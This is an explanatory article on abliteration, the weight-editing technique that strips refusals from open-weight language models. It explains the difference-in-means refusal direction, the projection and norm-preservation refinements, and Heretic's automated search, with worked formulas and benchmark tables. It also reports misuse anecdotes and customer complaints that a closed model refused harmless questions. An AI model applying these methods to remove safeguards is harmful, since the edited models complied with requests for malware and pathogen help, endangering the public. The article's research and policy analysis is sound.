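# Removing refusals from open-weight language models with less loss of capability

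## How can editing a model's weights remove its refusals?

Abliteration is a method of editing some of a language model's weights, without ordinary further training, so that the model stops refusing requests. The name blends "ablation" and "obliteration". The edit is meant to leave the model's knowledge, reasoning and fluency unchanged. How often it does so is disputed, and much of the work on the method since 2024 has tried to limit the damage to these abilities.

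The method requires access to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A model often has many billions of them, and it uses them to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their main models private. Customers reach those models through a website or a programming interface, so the companies can restrict or withdraw them. DeepSeek, Alibaba and others release open-weight models, which means they publish the weights as files. Anyone with enough computing power can run, alter and pass on an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall the copies or see what people ask them.

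Most developers train chat models to follow instructions but to refuse those that look harmful. This refusal training does not delete what a model learned earlier from books and web pages. A model that refuses to explain how a poison works may still have the chemistry in its weights, so an edit that removes only the refusals can lead it to give that explanation.

### The refusal direction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it, so the vector accumulates the results of every layer so far. Researchers call this vector the residual stream, and its values for a particular text are called activations. The vector can be pictured as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some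 directions in that space correspond to recognisable properties of the text, such as its sentiment or language. The further the arrow extends along one of these directions, the more strongly the property is present.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues looked for a direction of this kind for refusal in 13 popular open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion weights. In each one, they found a single direction that largely controlled whether the model refused.

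They estimated the direction by a difference in means. One runs a set of harmful requests through the model and records the activations at a chosen layer, then does the same with a set of harmless requests. Averaging each set gives two vectors, and subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives the candidate direction:

d = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless), and r = d / |d|

Dividing by the length |d| makes r a vector of length 1. Suppose a model has only two dimensions, and two harmful requests give the activations (3, 5) and (5, 5), while two harmless ones give (0, 1) and (2, 1). The averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1). Their difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so r = (0.6, 0.8). Averaging largely cancels the differences among harmful requests and leaves whatever separates the two sets as a whole.

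The direction r might represent something other than refusal, because harmful and harmless requests also differ in vocabulary and topic. A model might also represent a request's harmfulness separately from the signal that triggers refusal. The evidence for calling r a refusal direction therefore comes from adding and removing it. Models refused harmless requests when Arditi and colleagues added r to the residual stream, and mostly stopped refusing harmful ones when the researchers erased it. Both effects would be unlikely if r merely accompanied refusal.

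Later researchers have questioned whether the 2024 finding is complete. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that different kinds of refusal, such as those made for safety reasons or because the model lacks an ability, have geometrically distinct directions, although steering along any of them had much the same effect. Nearly every method of abliteration still starts from that finding of 2024.

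### From a direction to a permanent edit

Erasing a direction while a model runs requires software that intervenes at each step. Building the same operation into the weights makes it permanent, so the edited model runs like any other.

A layer adds to the residual stream by multiplying some input x by a weight matrix W, which gives the output Wx. The edit replaces W with

W' = W − λ r rᵀ W

Here rᵀ is r written as a row, so rᵀWx is a single number that measures how far the layer's output extends along the refusal direction. Multiplying that number by r gives a vector, which the formula scales by λ and subtracts from the output. At λ = 1 the edit removes the whole component along r, and at λ = 0.5 it removes half.

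If r is again (0.6, 0.8) and a layer's output is (2, 1), the output's component along r is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) leaves (0.8, −0.6). This new output has no component along r, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. Its length also falls from about 2.24 to exactly 1. At half strength, the output would be (1.4, 0.2), with a length of about 1.41 and half the original component along r.

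The edit leaves an output of (4, −3) unchanged because it is at right angles to r, and reduces (3, 4) to zero because it points along r. In this two-dimensional example, all the outputs that remain possible lie on a single line. A real model's residual stream has thousands of dimensions and the edit removes only one, so intuitively most other behaviour should survive. The reasons this expectation can fail include the shrinkage and the fact that harmless activations usually have a component along r too (1.4 for the average of (1, 1) above).

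Editing the weights can have exactly the same effect as erasing r at run time. At any layer, the residual stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that earlier layers have added. If the edit removes the part along r from everything written to the stream, the sum has no part along r either. People often edit only some of the matrices, which weakens the refusal signal without eliminating it.

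### How it differs from fine-tuning and from jailbreaks

Fine-tuning, the older way to change what a model does, trains the model further on chosen examples. An algorithm compares the model's answers with the desired ones, calculates how to change each adjustable weight to narrow the gap, and repeats this many times. Removing refusals this way generally requires examples of the compliant answers the model should give. The difference in means requires only requests, and the change to the weights is calculated from a formula, without a training run. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026), which compares such methods across several families of models, puts the requirements at a few hundred contrasting prompts and a single graphics processor.

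Before abliteration, fine-tuning could already remove an open-weight model's refusals cheaply. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 commentary in the counterterrorism journal *CTC Sentinel*, cites a case in which fine-tuning for less than $200 cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter open model to about one percent. The more visible change is in the skill required, which has fallen because tools such as the open-source program Heretic now automate the work. According to Futurism, Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago's business school, thinks that removing safety features once took a better-informed and more persistent person and is now much easier for the average person.

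A jailbreak is a prompt worded so that a model answers something it would normally refuse, for example by presenting the request as a poem. It doesn't change the model's weights, it may work only some of the time, and the operator of a hosted model can add filters against it. An abliterated model answers such requests without special wording. This difference matters when interpreting safety evaluations. NIST, the US standards agency, found GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, potentially more robust against jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. But it added that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards however well the model does on such tests.

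### How common the models are and who wants them

Hugging Face, the main public platform for sharing models, listed more than 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to the NPR report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WXXI News). The report also cites research by NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium based at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, which found that abliterated models on the platform now outnumber those whose refusals were removed by other methods. A tenfold rise in listings need not mean ten times as many users, because one original model can lead to dozens of entries in different sizes and file formats. Downloads might be a better guide, and *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) mentions millions of them across the sharing platforms. Orr co-founded Alice, a company that sells AI security services.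 Nobody can say with confidence what people do with the models, because the models run on private machines and send no record to anyone.

The earliest motive for removing refusals in the popular literature is annoyance at needless ones. In *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration*, which introduced many hobbyists to the method, Labonne (2024) granted that refusals are crucial for preventing misuse but complained that they make a model less flexible and responsive. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, many customers objected that it refused harmless questions because they touched on cybersecurity or biology, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. Because Fable 5 is a closed model, these customers could not edit its weights, though they could switch to another model.

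Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, objects to refusals on principle. He told NPR that a very small set of companies decides what is acceptable, which he thinks creates a stifling intellectual climate. He also said that a language model is a tool for retrieving information, much like a search engine. He fears that only the powerful will have unrestricted models.

Security testers have a more practical reason to remove refusals. They have to imitate attackers, and a model that refuses to write attack code is of little use for that. Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, accepts this use even though his company warns about abliterated models, and Samuel Hunter of NCITE told NPR that police might use a modified model to simulate possible terrorist attacks. Researchers also remove refusals, as Arditi and colleagues did to learn how refusal works inside a model. Evaluators may do it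 to find out what a model could do for someone else who removed its refusals. Anthropic did this with GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the company's researchers made an abliterated version and found that they could weaken its refusals while it still performed most of its normal tasks.

The evidence of misuse is so far anecdotal. NPR reported on accounts on X whose owners said they had generated pornography with abliterated models, a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched an attack with an "uncensored" AI, and a user of a cybercrime forum who recommended Heretic to someone planning scam calls. These cases show that people with bad intentions know about the models, but not how often the models have made a difference.

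Tests of whether edited models comply with dangerous requests give clearer results. Orr's team used Heretic on six models and gave each one 110 dangerous requests before and after the edit. The original models consistently refused, and the edited versions complied with 96 to 100 percent of the requests. Orr concludes that the strength of a model's original safety training has no effect on its resistance to abliteration, but six models is a small sample for such a broad claim. *Guardrails Under Test* describes a pilot by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism that tested 27 systems, including two models with their safety training removed. Those two complied with 89 and 100 percent of the terrorism-related requests.

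But a model that complies may not give competent help. The commentary notes that a response full of confident nonsense doesn't help a would-be attacker. A model damaged by its edit might produce more of these responses. Hunter worries instead about encouragement. He described abliterated models that respond to a plan for violence with bubbly enthusiasm, which he thinks could draw an isolated person further into the plan, whatever the quality of the instructions.

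### The argument over selling access

Most individuals can't run the strongest open-weight models because very large models need expensive hardware. Abliteration.ai, a Palo Alto startup founded in 2025, hosts edited models and charges for their use, so its customers don't need that hardware. In August 2026 it released a service built on GLM-5.3. In October it released a cheaper version built on a model from DeepSeek, as Wright (2026) reported in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’*.

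The company presents itself as a supplier to defenders. Its marketing page *Use Case · Cybersecurity* gives the example of an engineer who needs to reproduce a known software flaw in an isolated lab to confirm that a patch works before it goes live. The company argues that safety-trained models treat all such work as risky and refuse it even when the engineer is authorised to do it. Attackers don't face this delay if they use models whose refusals have been removed. In SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, one of the founders says defenders should be able to "move as fast as possible".

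This is a reasonable account of a real problem. It is harder to establish whether the company mostly serves the people it describes. It told Gizmodo that its models will not produce text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm, and it offers customers a moderation layer for setting their own limits. But it had not introduced robust identity checks when SC Media wrote about it, so it relied largely on users' word that they were defenders. The company also advertises a full audit trail and, on its home page, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, a policy of retaining neither inputs nor outputs. The two promises are compatible if the customer keeps the records, but the company would then be poorly placed to notice abuse. Journalists at TechCrunch found that the service granted requests for password-stealing code and for help cultivating a dangerous pathogen.

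Critics object to the business itself. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert cited by SC Media, compares abliterated models to sociopaths and predicts that people will use them to cause harm. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations finds it alarming that American companies can sell access to dangerous capabilities without regulation. Some security firms find the models valuable for advanced testing, while others would rather fine-tune an existing model for that work.

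Part of the dispute concerns open weights in general. Anthropic's researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, argue that the model's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do, but concede that defenders can benefit from the same capabilities. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and Wright (2026), in *AI's ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China*, contends that fears about open weights have at least as much to do with winning the AI race as with safety. Anthropic's commercial interest does not make the test results wrong, and people who don't compete with the open developers also worry about removable safeguards. *Guardrails Under Test* describes open models as one of the most valuable developments in the field because of cost, privacy and national independence, and calls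 for refusals that nobody could remove without destroying the capability that makes the model useful.

Abliteration.ai says its edit avoids such a trade-off. Its website states that apart from refusal "everything else is left alone" and that the original model's reasoning and coding strength is unchanged. Anthropic's own edited GLM-5.3 could still do most of its normal tasks, but not all of them. *Guardrails Under Test* warns that models stripped of refusals can perform measurably worse than the originals and behave quite differently.

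## Why does the edit damage other behaviour, and do projection and norm preservation help?

Abliteration can leave a model almost undamaged or remove much of its ability to do arithmetic. Young's *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) applied several abliteration tools to models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and tested the results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. According to Young's later study, the change in accuracy ranged from a gain of 1.51 percentage points to a loss of 18.81. Multi-step arithmetic is especially sensitive to the edit because the model writes out a chain of intermediate results, and a small disturbance early in the chain can lead to a wrong final answer.

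Removing one direction out of thousands shouldn't damage other behaviour if that direction represents only refusal. Researchers and hobbyists have proposed several reasons why it sometimes does. The refusal direction may overlap with activations that ordinary requests need, or zero may be the wrong value for the activations' component along it. The edit also changes the lengths of the weight vectors. In some models, a few extreme values distort the estimate of the direction. Jim Lai, who publishes abliterated models on Hugging Face, proposed the two best-known refinements, one for the overlap and one for the changed lengths, in blog posts in October and November 2025.

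### Overlap with ordinary activations

The difference in means includes everything that separates the harmful average from the harmless one. Part of that difference may lie along the harmless average, which is roughly the model's state when it answers an ordinary request. The edit applies to all text, so removing this part also changes how the model handles ordinary requests.

Lai (2025), in *Projected Abliteration*, looked for such an overlap in Gemma 3 12B Instruct. He used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The refusal direction had a positive similarity to the harmful average and a negative one to the harmless average. Lai concluded that the direction combines a push towards refusal with a push away from compliance. He saw no justification for removing the second push, because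 the developers had already tuned how the model answers harmless requests and interfering would probably make those answers worse.

The negative sign is weaker evidence than it looks, because it could also appear in a model with no separate mechanism for avoiding compliance. The refusal direction is the harmful average minus the harmless one, so the sign is negative whenever the harmful average extends less far along the harmless direction than the harmless average does. Lai was unsure what the shared part means. It might be an unimportant difference in how the model represents helpfulness in the two contexts, something refusal depends on, or noise from a limited sample of prompts.

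His remedy, projected ablation, strips the shared part from the refusal direction before the edit. If u is the harmless average scaled to length 1, the new direction is

r' = r − (r · u) u

where r · u is the component of r along u. The result is then scaled back to length 1.

If r = (0.6, 0.8) as before and the harmless average points along (1, 0), the component of r along that average is 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 × (1, 0) from r leaves (0, 0.8), and scaling this to length 1 gives (0, 1). A layer output of (5, 0) lies entirely along the harmless direction. The plain edit at full strength would turn it into (3.2, −2.4), while the projected edit leaves it unchanged.

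Protecting harmless activations this way can leave part of the refusal signal in place. The plain edit reduces an output of (3, 4), which points straight along r, to zero. The projected edit reduces it only to (3, 0), which still has a component of 1.8 along r, down from 5. If later layers respond to the whole of r, some of the refusal signal still reaches them. The projection also protects only the average harmless activation. Individual requests differ from the average, and the edit still removes their components along (0, 1). It could therefore damage the model's response to an unusual but harmless request more than its response to a typical one.

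Lai acknowledged that others had used this kind of projection before. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) used the same algebra for nearly the opposite purpose, to stop models from refusing requests that merely sound dangerous while preserving their refusal of dangerous ones. Its method computes a "false refusal" direction from requests of the first kind, removes the part shared with the true refusal direction to protect true refusals, and ablates the rest.

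Lai's October article gave a rationale and described one edited model, but did not measure how projected and plain edits compare. The model answered harmful test prompts, though it still added disclaimers and framed its answers in terms of safety. Lai took this as confirmation that models encode harmfulness separately from refusal. The behaviour is consistent with that view, but the disclaimers could also have survived for other reasons.

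In the comments below the article, the developer of another abliteration tool reported that the projection gave slightly worse scores on a combined measure of refusals and side effects, but added that this didn't prove the idea wrong in general. The developer also objected to the theory, arguing that models are trained on harmless requests with compliant answers and harmful requests with refusals, so they have no opportunity to learn a difference between refusing and not complying. The developer further argued that if the edit removes a push away from compliance, the model should move towards compliance, which is the aim.

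Lai replied that he was concerned about the effect on harmless requests. The formula for the edit supports this concern, because it sets the component along r to zero whatever its sign. This removes a harmful request's push away from compliance, as the developer said, but it also removes any component of the opposite sign that a harmless request may have, which moves that request away from where training had left it. Lai speculated that the edited model might comply too readily and make things up. Neither he nor the developer gave measurements of how far harmless requests move or whether the movement matters.

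### Whether zero is the right value

Erasing a direction sets the component along it to zero. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) argues that zero often doesn't correspond to "no refusal", because typical activations can lie far from zero. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and the constant here is the component's ordinary level when the model isn't refusing. Removing refusal should return the component to that level, since setting it to zero can push activations away from their normal range and cause new problems.

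In the earlier two-dimensional example, the harmless average was (1, 1) and the harmful average (4, 5). Their components along r = (0.6, 0.8) are 1.4 and 6.4. Plain ablation sets both to 0, which is 1.4 below the ordinary level for harmless requests. Marshall and colleagues instead replace an activation v with

v' = v − (v · r) r + (a · r) r

where a is the harmless average. In the example, this sets every component along r to 1.4. Adding the full difference of 5 on top would bring it to 6.4 and should make the model refuse, even when the request is harmless. The researchers call the method affine concept editing.

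Marshall and colleagues tested ablation with the offset restored on ten open-weight models, with Llama 3 70B judging whether each answer was a refusal. The most striking difference from plain ablation appeared in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network that passes a running state from one token to the next instead of using a transformer's attention. Plain ablation made it produce digits, punctuation and fragments of words, but with the offset restored it gave a grammatical answer to the same harmful request. They inspected the activations and found that plain ablation was a much stronger intervention in this model than in Llama 2.

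So ignoring the offset can wreck a model, but this evidence comes from one model with an unusual architecture. Arditi and colleagues had ablated refusal in 13 transformers, and Marshall and colleagues did not dispute that the method worked there. Marshall and colleagues measured refusal and looked at sample answers, but did not test knowledge or reasoning. It is therefore unknown how much the offset contributes to a transformer losing a few points in maths. The correction also didn't give perfect control over refusal, and in preliminary experiments a more sophisticated method of erasing a concept often made control worse.

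Projected ablation handles the same problem differently. It uses a direction perpendicular to the harmless average, so the average has no component along that direction and there is no offset to restore. The affine method keeps the original direction but sets the component along it to a different value.

Projection discards more of the measured difference between the harmful and harmless averages as r overlaps more with the harmless average, while the affine method keeps all of it. In the example, r is almost parallel to the harmless average (1, 1), so projection leaves a direction of about (−0.71, 0.71). The two averages are only 0.71 apart along that direction, compared with 5 along r, though the example exaggerates the loss because it has only two dimensions. But a weight matrix can't add a constant by itself, so making the affine method permanent would require an extra term that many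 models don't have. Marshall and colleagues applied the affine method to activations while the model was running.

### Changed lengths

When the plain edit removes a component from a layer's output, the output gets shorter, as (2, 1) did in the earlier example. Its squared length falls by the square of the removed component.

The shortening affects more than the refusal direction because transformers repeatedly normalise their activations, rescaling each vector to a standard size before using it. Removing one part of a vector therefore leaves the rest larger after normalisation. For example, the part of (2, 1) at right angles to r has a length of 1. Rescaling the whole vector to length 1 shrinks that part to about 0.45 in the original output but leaves it at 1 in the edited one, so the next layer would receive more than twice as much of it.

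*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), a study of how models compensate for interventions unrelated to refusal, finds that the shrinkage is specific to deletion. Deleting a component puts the residual stream in what the study calls "the shrinking regime", where later normalisation has a real effect that experimenters need to control for. Replacing a component with a large value of the opposite kind can lengthen the stream instead. Plain abliteration at full strength is a deletion, so it should shrink the stream.

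How much the vector shrinks depends on how much of it lay along r. Removing a component a tenth as long as the vector shortens it by only 0.5 percent, while removing one half as long shortens it by 13 percent. Shrinkage is therefore a plausible cause of serious damage in models where the refusal component is large, or where small changes accumulate over dozens of edited layers, but it is a less convincing explanation in other models.

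Lai's second refinement preserves the lengths of the rows in the weight matrices. Each row produces one number in the layer's output, and a longer row generally produces larger numbers. The plain edit changes some rows more than others. In *Norm-Preserving Biprojected Abliteration* (2025), Lai argued that this disturbs the relative scales to which the model's normalisation layers adapted during training. His norm-preserving ablation separates each row into a length and a direction, removes the refusal component from the matrix of directions, and then restores every row's original length.

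Restoring the row lengths can bring back part of what the edit removed. For example, a matrix with the single column (2, 1) has a component of 2 along r = (0.6, 0.8). The plain edit changes the column to (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r. Each row is just one number, and the original row lengths were 2 and 1, so restoring them gives (2, −1). This has a component of 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4 along r, a fifth of the original.

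Keeping the length of each row also doesn't keep the length of each output. Suppose r is (0.6, 0.8) and a matrix passes its input on unchanged, so that its rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The plain edit shortens the rows to lengths 0.8 and 0.6, and restoring their lengths gives (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6). The input (0.8, −0.6) is at right angles to r, so the plain edit leaves its output unchanged. After norm preservation, the same input produces (1, −1), which is about 41 percent longer and has a new component of −0.2 along r. In a real matrix, a row usually has thousands of entries and changes little in length, so these side effects should be far smaller. But the mathematics alone doesn't guarantee that norm preservation causes less disturbance, so the case for it has to rest on tests.

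### Lai's results on Gemma 3

Between his two main refinements, Lai tried another, called biprojection. People often measure the refusal direction at one layer and use it to edit other layers. The harmless average differs from layer to layer, so biprojection also removes the part of the refusal direction that overlaps with the harmless average of the layer being edited. Lai reported that some refusals came back.

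Lai attributed the return of refusals to self-repair. He cited McGrath and colleagues, who found that when researchers disable one layer of a language model, other layers compensate for around 70 percent of the lost computation. A simpler possibility is that the edit removed less of the refusal signal, because each projection moves the direction further from the one that best separates harmful from harmless requests. Lai's article contains no experiment that distinguishes the two explanations.

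Lai published scores from the UGI Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, for the combined method, which uses both the projections and norm preservation. He took the UGI score as a sign of how well the edit removed refusals and the NatInt score as a measure of reasoning. The original Gemma 3 12B Instruct scored 19.58 on UGI and 18.72 on NatInt. A plain abliterated version scored 32.08 and 18.64, and the version made with the combined method scored 32.61 and 21.33. On NatInt, the plain version was therefore only 0.08 points below the original, while the combined version was 2.61 points above it.

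Lai suggested that refusal training had been suppressing some of the model's reasoning and that the edit released it. Other researchers have called this kind of loss from safety training a "safety tax". But the plain edit raised the UGI score almost as much without improving the NatInt score, so removing refusals can't explain the gain by itself. Lai's explanation works only if the plain edit released the same ability but also destroyed about as much through its side effects. This may have happened, but the scores don't show it.

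The claim also rests on one set of published scores for one model, with no indication of how much they would vary if someone repeated the edit. Lai wrote in the comments that he should have taken better notes on his final work with this model. He said the connection with the safety tax warrants further investigation. The scores make it plausible that a refined edit can leave reasoning intact on Gemma 3, but they are weak evidence that it improves reasoning.

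### Extreme values in the activations

Lai found that a few of the numbers in Gemma 3's activations were far larger than the rest. These outliers made the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts look almost parallel, which obscured the difference between them. Unless he limited the outliers' influence, conventional abliteration made the model's output ungrammatical. He didn't have this problem with Nemo Instruct, a model of similar size, and blamed a feature of Gemma 3's architecture.

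A single channel, meaning one position in the vector, can do a lot of harm. We can extend the earlier example with a third number that is about 1,000 for every request, averaging 1,000 for the harmless requests and 1,010 for the harmful ones. This 1 percent difference might be an accident of the prompts, but it makes the difference in means (3, 4, 10), and most of that vector's length comes from the third channel. Ablating this direction turns the harmless average from (1, 1, 1000) into roughly (−239, −319, 199). The edit removes four fifths of the large value and changes the two small ones by hundreds of times their original size.

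Projection happens to help in this example. The harmless average lies almost entirely along the third channel, so removing the overlap leaves a direction close to (3, 4, 0), and the edit leaves the large value in place. Projection may matter more in models with strong outliers partly for this reason. Lai's Gemma experiments can't confirm this, because he treated the outliers separately and didn't report what projection would have done alone. His November article adds that outliers very probably encode information the model needs, so an edit that changes their size could harm the model even if the direction is otherwise correct.

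Young found a more extreme failure in the later model Gemma-4-31B, where the plain edit didn't reduce refusals at all. The model refused 90.1 percent of the harmful test prompts after the edit, compared with 89.3 percent before. None of the milder edits that the automatic search tried brought refusals below 98 percent on the search's development prompts. Refusals fell only in trials that changed the model's predictions by more than thirty times the study's limit.

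Unusually large values in some channels of the normalisation layers don't by themselves explain why one model resisted the edit and the other didn't. Young notes that other people have blamed these outliers for similar failures on Gemma 3. But the older Gemma-2-27B has them too, and the plain edit had some effect there. Young didn't test the cause.

### Plain and refined edits compared

Young's study is the best independent test of Lai's refinements. It uses ten models to compare a plain difference-in-means edit with MPOA, which combines projection and norm preservation. For both methods, the tool Heretic searched for good versions of the edit under the same limit on KL divergence, which measures how far the edited model's predictions had moved from the original's. The limit applied only to the first token of answers to harmless prompts. Young then used a separate model as a judge to measure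 residual refusal, the share of 972 harmful prompts that each edited model still refused.

| Model | Original | Plain edit | MPOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76.8% | 47.4% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9% | 74.3% | 14.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88.3% | 73.8% | 45.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.3% | 90.1% | 40.4% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 83.2% | 33.5% | 3.6% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.1% | 68.3% | 65.0% |
| Mistral-Small-2409 | 55.7% | 32.8% | 6.9% |
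| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 73.6% | 28.5% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 20.6% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.5% | 54.6% | 18.0% |

MPOA left fewer refusals than the other edit on every model. The difference was 43.5 percentage points on Qwen2.5-32B, about 60 on Qwen3.8-27B, and only 3.3 on Olmo-3.1-32B, where most refusals remained after both edits.

The table shows one run for each combination of model and method, and the search is partly random. When Young repeated the searches on the two smallest models, residual refusal changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. From these repeats, Young estimated that a difference between two runs must exceed about 26 points to be clearly distinguishable from chance. Six of the ten differences between plain edits and MPOA exceed that threshold. Any one of the other four could be due to chance, but all ten favour MPOA, which would be unlikely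 if the refinements had no effect.

These figures measure how much refusal each method removed within a limit on side effects, so they don't directly show that the refined edits did less damage. The limit is also an imperfect proxy for lost ability, because Young found no correlation between an edit's first-token KL divergence and its effect on capability tests. In some searches, the best edit was well within the limit, so two edits that both satisfied it may have changed the model by different amounts.

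Young's capability tests fill part of this gap. They covered general knowledge, maths, following instructions and two sets of programming tasks. Averaged over the five tests, the change from the original ranged from a loss of 4.2 percentage points to a gain of 0.9 across all the main edits, including every plain and MPOA model in the table. So on most models MPOA removed many more refusals than the plain edits without a large loss on these tests, which supports using the refinements. The plain edits, when an automatic search had tuned them, were not very destructive either, and their weakness was mainly that they left so many refusals in place.

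The comparison can't separate the effects of the two refinements, because MPOA applies both. Young also tested a method that restores row lengths without projecting out the harmless average. After that edit, Qwen2.5-7B still refused 52.6 percent of the harmful prompts and Qwen3.5-4B refused 73.8 percent, far more than after MPOA. However, this method also finds its refusal direction in a completely different way, which could account for the result, so the result doesn't establish that norm preservation achieves little alone. The only reported trial of projection alone is in a comment by the tool's developer under Lai's article, which said that scores were slightly worse but gave no figures. Separating the effects would require testing four versions of the edit (with neither refinement, each one alone, and both) several times on the same models. Heretic also uses a compact approximation instead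 of restoring row lengths exactly, so Young's figures describe the method as people commonly use it and may differ a little from the results of Lai's formula.

### A more complete edit can do more damage

The edit is weaker in four of the models, both Gemmas and both OLMos, because they normalise each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream. The normalisation scales the channels by different amounts, so an output with no component along the refusal direction can gain one. Young ran a version of MPOA that corrects for this.

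Residual refusal fell on all four models, by 3.1 points on OLMo-2-32B, 4.2 on Gemma-2-27B, 7.5 on Olmo-3.1-32B and 19.9 on Gemma-4-31B. Average capability also fell sharply on two of them, by 21.4 points on Gemma-4-31B and 8.1 on OLMo-2-32B. Programming scores fell most. Gemma-4-31B lost 53 points on HumanEval, a test in which models write short programs, compared with about 10 on general knowledge. OLMo-2-32B lost 13.4 points on HumanEval and 19.2 on the other set of programming tasks, while its refusals fell by only 3.1 points.

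Each of these results comes from a single run, and Young didn't establish why the correction did so much damage on two models and not on the others. It may have removed something that programming depends on, or its arithmetic may have disturbed channels that the uncorrected edit left alone. Projection and norm preservation were both used on these models and did not prevent the damage. The correction also did little for Olmo-3.1-32B, which still refused more than half of the harmful prompts.

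## What does automatic search against KL divergence achieve?

The formula for the edit leaves several decisions open, such as which layer to take the refusal direction from, which layers to edit and how strongly to edit them. Good choices for one model can be poor for another, and users of the early tools often had to find them by trial and error. Heretic, which Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released in November 2025, automates this search. It tries many versions of the edit and looks for those that remove the most refusals while changing the model's other predictions the least.

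Whether this protects the model's abilities depends on what the program measures, because a search can only select for things that affect its scores.

### How the search works

Heretic scores each version of the edit on refusals and on change from the original model. It estimates the number of harmful test requests that the model still refuses by looking for typical refusal phrases in the answers, and it measures the first-token KL divergence from the original model on harmless requests. It then chooses which version to try next from all the scores so far.

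The search uses both scores because either alone would favour useless edits. An unedited model has a KL divergence of zero but still refuses as often as before, and a model that produces only gibberish never refuses. Both scores are also quick to compute, so a program can test many candidates. Young's *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* reports that a full run of standard benchmarks on one model with 7 billion parameters takes four to six hours on a graphics processor, which would be impractical to repeat for every candidate.

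The two goals usually conflict. Suppose a search has tried four versions of an edit on 100 harmful requests, with these invented results:

| Edit | Refusals left | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.02 |
| B | 20 | 0.08 |
| C | 35 | 0.15 |
| D | 5 | 0.40 |

Edit C leaves more refusals than B and has a higher KL divergence, so on these scores nobody would choose it. A, B and D are harder to rank because each step from A to B to D removes more refusals but also raises the KL divergence. These three form the Pareto front, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on both scores.

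The search can find the front, but someone still has to choose a point on it. Someone who accepts a KL divergence of up to 0.2 would choose B, and someone who accepts up to 0.5 would choose D. Both would reject C, even if it were the only edit that left the model's arithmetic intact.

### A comparison with simpler tools

*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* tested Heretic in December 2025 against three other tools, DECCP, ErisForge and FailSpy. The study covered sixteen models. DECCP and ErisForge are single-pass tools, meaning they estimate the refusal direction and apply one edit without searching for a better one.

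Heretic worked on all sixteen models, including one that isn't a transformer. DECCP worked on eleven, ErisForge on nine and FailSpy on five. These totals exaggerate Heretic's advantage over DECCP, because nobody tried DECCP on four of the other five models. FailSpy's total is low because it depends on a software library that didn't support most of the models.

The study reports refusals and KL divergence for eight of the models after Heretic's edit. Zephyr-7B refused 2 of 100 harmful requests, with a KL divergence of 0.076, while StableLM-2-12B refused 54, with a divergence of 1.605. Divergence ranged from 0.043 for DeepSeek-7B to 1.646 for Qwen2.5-7B.

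Across the eight models, those with a higher KL divergence also tended to keep more refusals (the correlation was 0.87). Accepting more divergence should help to remove refusals from a given model, but this comparison is between different models, and some kept refusing even when the edit changed them a lot. The correlation also depends heavily on StableLM and Qwen2.5, and is only about 0.3 among the other six models. The study therefore shows that Heretic's edit was less effective on those two models, but doesn't establish that refusals generally rise with divergence.

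Only three models had benchmark scores both before and after the edit for more than one tool. The table gives the percentage-point change in accuracy on the maths test GSM8K, alongside Heretic's own scores for the same models.

| Model | KL divergence after Heretic | Refusals after Heretic (of 100) | GSM8K, Heretic | GSM8K, DECCP | GSM8K, ErisForge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.043 | 16 | −4.47 | −0.99 | −0.23 |
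| Mistral-7B | 0.317 | 16 | −0.15 | −0.91 | −0.23 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.248 | 25 | −18.81 | +1.51 | −0.38 |
| Mean | | | −7.81 | −0.13 | −0.28 |

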